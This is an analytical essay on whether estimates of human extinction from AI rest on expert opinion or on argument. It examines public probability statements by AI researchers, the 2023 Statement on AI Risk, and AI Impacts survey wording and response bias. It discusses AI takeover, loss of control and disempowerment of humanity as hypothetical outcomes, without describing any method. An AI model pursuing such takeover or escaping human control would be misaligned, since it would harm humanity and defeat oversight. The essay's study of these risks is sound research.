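# Is the risk of human extinction from AI supported by expert opinion or by rigorous argument?

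## What is claimed, and what could support it

The risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause the death of every human. Researchers have argued about it since at least the 1990s, mostly among themselves. It became general news in September 2026, when several people who build AI systems said publicly that they take it seriously and one of them estimated its probability.

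### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a post on X, which CBS News covered in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He gave no probability, and much of the post concerned what other people believe. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior staff voice fears in private that they soften for the press.

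Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Axios printed his reply to Coxon in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the most capable people. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

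Many headlines omitted the qualifications to Hubinger's figure. International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) that he considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low. He worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the estimate is his own, not Anthropic's.

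The next day the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing. He also called it very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%, NDTV added in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

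These remarks are harder to reconcile than they first appear. Someone with no method for choosing between 5% and 30% may still have grounds for rejecting 1%. However, Hinton's reason was that humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves. That is a good reason to be uncertain, but uncertainty alone does not support 10% in particular. The 10% figure also came from Derbyshire's question. A month earlier, Hinton had told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess (quoted in Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

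### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known earlier text is the *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another prominent pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff verified signatories by email or personal contact and that no leader of Meta had signed.

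Read plainly, the statement commits a signatory to the view that AI carries some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could honestly sign, because one thousandth of eight billion lives is an expected loss of eight million. The press release went further than the signatories had. Its headline placed the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which compares the size of the risks, while the signed statement compares their priority.

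Some signatories believed less than even a plain reading of the statement suggests. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, signed it and then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which he thought was a very low bar, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), another signatory, the roboticist Scott Niekum, described concerns ranging from near-term effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe.

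Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous, because it suggests a rogue machine and leaves out people who misuse one. They also thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. This was only their impression, though Schneier agreed with it. If they were right, the Statement differs from Hubinger's post in substance as well as tone, because Hubinger set a limit of ten years.

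The Center wrote in a preamble that it wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to make it widely known that many experts take them seriously. The list of names serves that purpose, but it is a poor way to find out how likely the signatories think extinction is.

### What "p(doom)" runs together

People in the field often summarize their view as a single number, p(doom), the probability of doom. Scribner describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that people differ over what counts as doom. Published estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this variation reflects real disagreement about the future, and some arises because people are answering different questions.

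Claims about AI risk differ in the outcome they describe. Extinction means the death of all humans, while disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's prospects on a comparable scale. Less severe catastrophes are defined by the number of people affected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population and recovery remains possible. A forecaster can consistently give a 15% chance to a catastrophe of that size and a 1% chance to extinction. The AI Impacts project's surveys of AI researchers asked about extinction and severe disempowerment together, and the median answer to one wording was 5%.

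News reports also differ on which outcome an expert's estimate refers to. Fortune quoted Hinton as giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the same range as his estimate for extinction, and Madhyamam Online's *AI could pose an existential threat* gives it for extinction within 30 years. Hinton may well have said all of these things on different occasions, but someone who reads only one of the reports won't know about the other versions.

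*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the probabilities that Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, once gave to several possible outcomes. He gave 22% to an AI takeover. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11% for deaths from a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. On these figures, a takeover is about as likely to leave most people alive, at least for those ten years, as to kill them. He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly damaging its future in that period, by whatever route. Christiano could therefore have answered "what is your p(doom)?" with 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is a probability of extinction, because his figures for deaths refer to most humans rather than all.

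The claims also cover different periods. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, and Hubinger about the next decade, which runs to 2036. The opening summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave Hubinger's figure as a risk "this decade". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so this error more than doubles the risk implied for that period. A figure with no date covers every future century in which AI exists, so it should be higher than a figure for either period.

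Some estimates of extinction risk assume that somebody builds the dangerous system. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and a 20% chance of extinction if it does. The unconditional estimate is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, leaving aside extinction by less advanced AI. The two estimates look like a disagreement when quoted separately, even though the same person holds both. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes the condition.

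Finally, the claims differ in what they assume people will do in the meantime. In September 2026, Christiano warned that humanity will permanently lose control of superintelligence if it builds it without more robust alignment, which leaves open how likely better alignment is. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised Hubinger's estimate as the risk "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post, as Axios printed it, contains no such condition. Without that condition, 10% is the risk that remains after everything Hubinger expects people to do about the problem, which is much more alarming than a 10% risk in a world that neglects it. Scribner reproduces a chart of experts' estimates of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 that makes a third assumption, that business continues on its current path. The chart gives 21.5% for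 harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Date or condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Hinton, on the BBC | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Hinton, in an earlier interview | 10–20% | AI takes over | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
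| Christiano | 20% | most humans die | within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay on the Yudkowsky and Soares book | 2.6% | misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | none |

International Business Times described several such estimates as different numbers for the same claim, that the default course is not safe. This is true only if the claim is so vague that almost anyone worried about AI would accept it.

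### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

Each of these figures is a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone whose credence in extinction is 10% considers it as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten balls. The figures are not based on a count of past cases, because no civilisation is known to have built superintelligence. Axios reported that inside AI companies, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

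Credences are still subject to rules. Nobody can consistently give extinction a higher probability than "extinction or disempowerment", for instance. There is also a rule for changing a credence when new evidence arrives, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

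new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader puts the probability of human extinction from AI within ten years at 5%, then learns that the alignment lead of a major AI company puts it above 10%. If the reader thinks such a statement would be 60% likely if extinction is coming and 30% likely if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds then move from 1:19 to 2:19, and the reader's new probability is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

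The inputs here are invented, and the dispute over the September statements is largely about what they should be. Critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that favours incumbents. A reader who fully accepts this will think the statement equally likely whether or not extinction is coming, so the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 5%. But Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, and told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. This is evidence that his post was sincere rather than marketing. Sincere people can still be wrong, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often beliefs like his turn out to be right.

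A reader can multiply the odds by 2 for each new statement only if the statements are independent. Three independent statements of that strength would raise the odds to 8 to 19, a credence of about 30%. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at one company, where they presumably heard many of the same arguments. Once the first had spoken, agreement from the others was less surprising, so their statements should be given ratios nearer to 1.

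### Opinions and first-order evidence

The reader in this example moved from 5% to 9.5% because of what somebody else believes, without learning anything about AI systems. First-order evidence bears on the question itself, such as how AI systems behave in tests, whether alignment methods still work on more capable models, and whether any weapon or disease could reach every human population. It also takes arguments to connect this evidence to an outcome that nobody has observed.

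Expert opinion can support a claim even when the public sees little of the evidence behind it. MyJoyOnline noted that Hubinger did not spell out how AI systems might wipe humans out. He may still have reasons, since he works on the subject professionally. Axios argued that such people deserve a hearing because they see models their companies have not yet released. On that view, an insider's opinion substitutes for evidence that outsiders cannot inspect, and it becomes less valuable as that evidence becomes public. Someone who has studied the same test results gains little from hearing that they worry Hubinger, apart from a check on their own reasoning.

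A claim can also have a sound argument behind it but little expert support. When a little-known mathematician completes a valid proof, the proof fully supports the theorem, even though nobody else believes it yet. Similarly, a sound argument for or against the risk of extinction from AI might exist in a paper that few AI researchers have read, and a poll of the profession would not detect it.

When expert opinion and argument point to different conclusions, people have to decide which to follow. *Existential Risk?*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published a week after the 2023 Statement, expresses respect for the scientists who had signed but says that its writer did not "get" how AI could cause extinction. Someone in that position could trust the signatories and assume that they have seen something, or ask them for the argument and judge it. Hinton has partly taken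 the first approach, adjusting his own estimate to take account of colleagues' views.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, pressed for the latter in September 2026. According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, he objected that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist does not make it scientific. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was not making a prediction but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which no one would get into. Hinton thus gives up any claim that the number is a measurement, but he still assumes what Huang disputed, because the car is frightening only if its chance of overturning is near 10%. Even if Huang is right that no science supports 10%, it does not follow that any supports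 a figure close to zero.

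## What surveys of AI researchers asked and found

Most published estimates of p(doom) come from people who chose to speak out, but a survey can collect answers to the same question from thousands of researchers who have never made a public statement about extinction. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known series of these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. When newspapers write that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, they are often citing this series.

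### Who received the surveys

AI Impacts invites researchers to its surveys based on what they have published. For the 2016 wave, it contacted researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, a total of 1,634 people according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In 2022 it invited authors from the same two conferences (NIPS had been renamed NeurIPS), and 738 people replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. The 2023 wave added four venues, went to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Authors from the new venues gave similar answers to authors from the original two, so the wider sample should not distort comparisons with 2022.

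The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50. Katja Grace, who has led all four waves of the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she took both steps to keep people with strong views on extinction from dominating the sample. Still, nobody knows how the 85% of invitees who did not respond would have answered.

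AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered 21 months before the results were published, so they cannot have been reacting to Coxon's resignation, which came in the month of publication, or to anything else that happened in 2025 or 2026.

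AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all of its questions were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022, so results can be compared across the three surveys.

### The four questions about extinction

Since 2022, the surveys have asked each respondent two questions about extinction. One, the outcomes question, goes to everyone. It asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This was the only question about extinction in 2016, when the median answer for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5%.

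Near the end of the survey, respondents also receive one of several questions about a more specific outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differ in what they say about its cause and date:

- The general question asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause this outcome.
- The loss-of-control question asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause it.
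- The century question repeats the general question and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one version of the question. In 2023, about half of those who answered saw the general question, and about a quarter saw each of the others. Because the assignment is random, the groups should hold similar opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers is probably due to the wording. Only 655 people answered the century question because most respondents were given a different version, not because most skipped it, as some critics had thought. Overall, 95% of respondents answered one of the versions.

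None of these questions is about extinction alone. Grace writes that she included disempowerment to cover outcomes that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low, since several respondents wrote in about other disasters. Reporting the median as "the risk of extinction" therefore goes beyond what the respondents said.

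### What the wording changed in 2023

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Century | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column shows the share of respondents who gave a chance of 10% or higher. The published text has "greater than 10%", but a chart caption in the preprint, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, has "10% or higher". The caption must be right, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%. At most half of that group can have answered above 10%, but the column shows 51%. The wording matters because many respondents answer exactly 10%.

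Respondents gave slightly lower probabilities on the century question than on the general question, as they should when a time limit is added. As a group, they seem to expect that if AI destroys or disempowers humanity, it will probably do so within a century.

The answers to the loss-of-control question are more troubling. That question covers only extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, while the general question covers extinction caused by any AI advances, including through deliberate misuse and war. A consistent person therefore cannot give the loss-of-control question a higher probability than the general one. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, against 16.2% for the group asked the general question. With groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 wave showed a gap in the same direction, 20.5%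 against 15.7%, though each group had only about 150 people.

Adding a few words about the cause raised the mean by about 3 percentage points and the median from 5% to 10%. There are at least two possible explanations. Mentioning a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine and so make it seem more likely. Or some respondents may have thought the loss-of-control question was only about what would happen if control were lost.

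The outcomes question shifted answers further, again in the opposite direction from what the wording would suggest. Its "extremely bad" category is at least as broad as "extinction or disempowerment", and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists, which should if anything raise the risk, yet the mean answer was only 9%. This time the difference cannot be due to who answered, because everyone who saw one of the other questions also saw this one. The most likely reason is the format. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so they had the good ones in view and could give more to disaster only by giving less to another outcome.

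The two formats also give different trends, so the same survey could be reported as showing that researchers had become less worried or that they had not. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the mean answer to the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

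Grace and colleagues found similar framing effects on questions about dates. They asked half of the respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. These are two ways of asking for the same forecast, but one group's answers implied an even chance after 34 years and the other's after 17. Their questions about automating all tasks and automating all occupations sound nearly alike but produced dates decades apart.

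The largest framing effect on record comes from an experiment that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023, in which college graduates, rather than AI researchers, estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a median of 5% would mean very little.

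Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would. A researcher whose real estimate is one in a million, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI also gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. If reflecting on rare events lowers estimates, one might expect their answers to be lower. These are fair points against the idea that people round up tiny estimates, but weaker ones against the possibility that many respondents have no settled estimate and produce one to suit the question. The direct test would be to show AI researchers the lightning examples.

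### The December 2024 results

In the latest wave, the median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio.hu also reports a mean of 18.2% for the three wordings combined, based on 1,489 answers. Among these respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers became somewhat more worried between 2023 and December 2024, but the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of the answers are 10% or higher. In 2023 the share answering 10% or more was about 47% across the three wordings, weighted by the number of answers, and by December 2024 it was 51%. The combined mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

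The mean is much higher than the median because the answers are skewed toward high probabilities. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay the same if the most worried respondents changed their answers from 30% to 90%, but the mean would rise. An answer can be 90 percentage points above the median of 10% but only 10 points below it, so the lowest answers don't offset the highest ones in the mean.

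Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for this wave as 1%, 10% and 25%. These divide the respondents into four equal groups, ordered by their answers, and the lowest three groups can average at most 1%, 10% and 25% respectively. For the overall mean to be 18%, the most worried quarter must average at least 36%, and so accounts for at least half of the mean.

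The same set of answers can therefore be reported accurately in several ways. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 18%, the median was 10%, and one in four researchers in the sample gave 1% or less.

### When researchers name their own worry

The AI Impacts surveys ask about extinction directly. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the surveys.

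For their own survey, the researchers at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. They sent the emails in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", with a blank space for the answer. The researchers read the 3,718 replies and sorted them into 51 categories, allowing up to three per reply.

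Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the replies. Malicious use came up most often (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

The 3.4% figure depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though AI Impacts would include at least some of these in its extinction questions. Adding all three gives at most 8.4%, which would put the combined category close to misinformation. No worry was very common. Existential risk came sixteenth in a long list, well ahead of damage to the environment, which 1.3% of the replies mentioned. Researchers who didn't mention a risk may still take it seriously, so the 1.3% figure doesn't imply that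 the other 98.7% think data centres do no environmental harm.

About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the others, who were much more likely to worry about hype. The low share who named existential risk or alignment therefore partly reflects doubt that very powerful AI will arrive, rather than confidence that it would be safe.

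### How "10% likely" and "not my main worry" fit together

The same researcher could give at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment from AI, as half of the researchers in one survey did, and not mention it in the other survey, where hardly anybody did. She might think it most likely to happen in the second half of the century, while she sees people using AI for fraud and propaganda every day. Asked for one worry, she might name fraud because it is certain, it is happening now and she can do something about it. If every researcher considered extinction the second-greatest worry and wrote down only the greatest, the University College London team would have recorded 0%.

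The AI Impacts sample also provides evidence of this pattern. In December 2024, 83% of respondents said that the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. The group's median answer on extinction or disempowerment was 10%, but concern about misinformation was more widespread, as it was in the London group.

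Optimists can also give high estimates of the risk. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The London team found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. Someone who expects a 70% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of catastrophe could hold that view.

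A 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a sceptic might expect respondents who believed that figure to mention extinction before hype or bias. Perhaps many respondents do not treat the figure as a belief to act on, and give it only when surveyed. The framing effects are some evidence for this. But people often worry more about near and familiar problems than about larger, more remote ones, even when they do not doubt the larger risks.

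### Other samples, other answers

The answers depend on who is asked, and this is clearest when the questions are nearly the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors answered a version of the outcomes question. They gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, while respondents to the AI Impacts surveys before and after it gave 5%. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents were certain that the effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity would be good.

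*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is at the other end of the range. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event, whose median answer before the event fell in the band from 40% to 60%. The question differed slightly from the general question it was adapted from, adding a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", but people who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already.

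The same is true of a February 2026 survey of people invited to a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause. At least one respondent put extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. The survey is a useful record of what people in this field believe, but it cannot show that informed people in general come to share their view, because the organisers invited people who already worked on the subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another study of a selected group, 272 specialists judged which AI risks matter most.

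Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which researchers in computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, agreed or disagreed with a statement instead of estimating a probability. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. These results are hard to compare with a median estimate of 5%, because one person may call a 5% chance plausible and another may not.

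Two news organisations ran much smaller polls in autumn 2026. The technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October, and the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers in November. Even if the samples had been random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points in the Cybernews poll and 14 in the Svenska Dagbladet poll. Neither poll can detect a shift as small as the one between AI Impacts' last two waves.

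Some recent polling concerns policy instead. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Of the respondents, 34% chose slower progress, 34% chose faster progress, and 29% chose the current speed. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the surveys, or the surveys may have reached different people. Supporting a slowdown, like signing the 2023 Statement, does not show how likely a researcher thinks extinction is.

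### Whether this is a consensus

Most researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys do not regard the risk as negligible. In 2023 a majority put the risk at 5% or more on all four questions, and by December 2024 half put it at 10% or more. These answers refute the claim that only a few eccentrics or people with something to sell take the danger seriously. However, a quarter of respondents in the latest wave put the risk at 1% or less.

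Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he concludes that a non-expert can usually trust an expert consensus, but that here "the field can't agree on anything". In the same wave, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety, and even larger majorities saw cause for concern in false information and the manipulation of public opinion. But in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

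The researchers surveyed did not reach a consensus on the probability itself. The median answer was 10%, but a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Moving from 1% to 25% means going from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 1 to 3, which would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33.

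## Whether the people surveyed are experts on extinction

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he cites the AI Impacts survey as showing that the median researcher sees about "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so he overstates what the researchers said. Even if reported accurately, the survey result would be evidence about the risk itself only if the respondents are typical of AI researchers and AI researchers know more than other people about how humanity might end.

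### What a 10% response rate leaves open

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its latest survey replied, and 51% of those who answered a question on extinction or disempowerment put the probability at 10% or more. People known to hold that view are therefore about 5% of everyone invited (0.10 × 0.51). The true share could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who did not reply would have answered below 10%, to 95% (5% + 90%), if they all would have answered 10% or more. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the people who did not reply.

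A larger survey would not help, because sending ten times as many invitations with the same response rate would leave the same range of 5% to 95%. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 wave was larger.

Neither extreme is plausible. Suppose instead that only 25% of all the invited researchers would answer 10% or more. To produce the observed result, about 20% of these more worried researchers would have had to reply, compared with only 6.5% of the others, making them about three times as likely to take part.

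AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this happened, based mostly on the 2023 wave. The best is that respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as the whole group. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so at most roughly a tenth work on AI safety.

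Few people could have left because of the extinction questions. About 15% of those who looked at the survey answered nothing, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

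AI Impacts also looked up details of people who did not reply. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower participation slightly reduces the survey's estimates of those risks.

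All this makes it hard to believe that the headline figure is due to respondents who were especially interested in the subject. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who didn't respond, because excluding the keenest respondents does not add the views of researchers who think the survey is misguided. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks motives like these might account for about 10% of non-response, though she considers even that unlikely.

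Suppose it is 10%, and that all of these people would have answered below 10%. They would make up 9% of everyone invited, and the share answering 10% or more would fall from 51% to about 46%. This small change would take the median below 10%, probably back to 5%. The finding that researchers see a substantial risk is therefore much more reliable than the finding that their median is 10%.

The University College London survey, in which few researchers named existential risk as their main worry, has a bigger problem of the same kind because its response rate was about 4%.

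### Objections from people on the invitation list

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

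He is right about the outcomes question. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment contain no such assumption, and a researcher who thinks these machines will never exist can answer 0%. Those questions also drew the higher answers, so the assumption does not seem to explain the high figures. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

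Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey, which he says invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism. Naming a mechanism might not lower the estimates, since the version of the question that specifies loss of control received the highest median in 2023. His complaint is a stronger objection to the reasoning behind the estimates, because respondents did not have to say how extinction would happen. Dietterich doubts that most of them carried out a careful risk analysis.

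Grace accepts much of this. She calls the answers rough estimates, and her team's paper, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, warns against treating them as "a reliable guide to objective truth". She defends the survey partly because it disproves the old claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction. She also argues that governments have to act on somebody's guess about the future, and she would rather they heard from thousands of fairly well-informed people. These are good reasons to run the survey, but they do not make the respondents experts on extinction.

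Other critics object to AI Impacts taking money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular donor, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce it on purpose. She also points out that she has written at length against the argument for extinction.

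Funders influence which surveys take place, but they don't control how respondents answer, and critics can check the wording of the questions. If money for surveys about extinction is as easy to find as Grace says, there may be more of them than surveys about surveillance or discrimination, and newspapers will have more figures about extinction to print.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that the sample leans towards junior people, and she notes that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. It isn't clear which way a shortage of senior researchers would push the results. Samuel Marks says that more senior staff at Anthropic tend to be more worried.

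### What a layperson can check

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would be a sample of people who know how to build AI systems, which is a different skill from forecasting what those systems will do to society. Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on microbiology, public health and military security, and whether anyone would stop it depends on politics.

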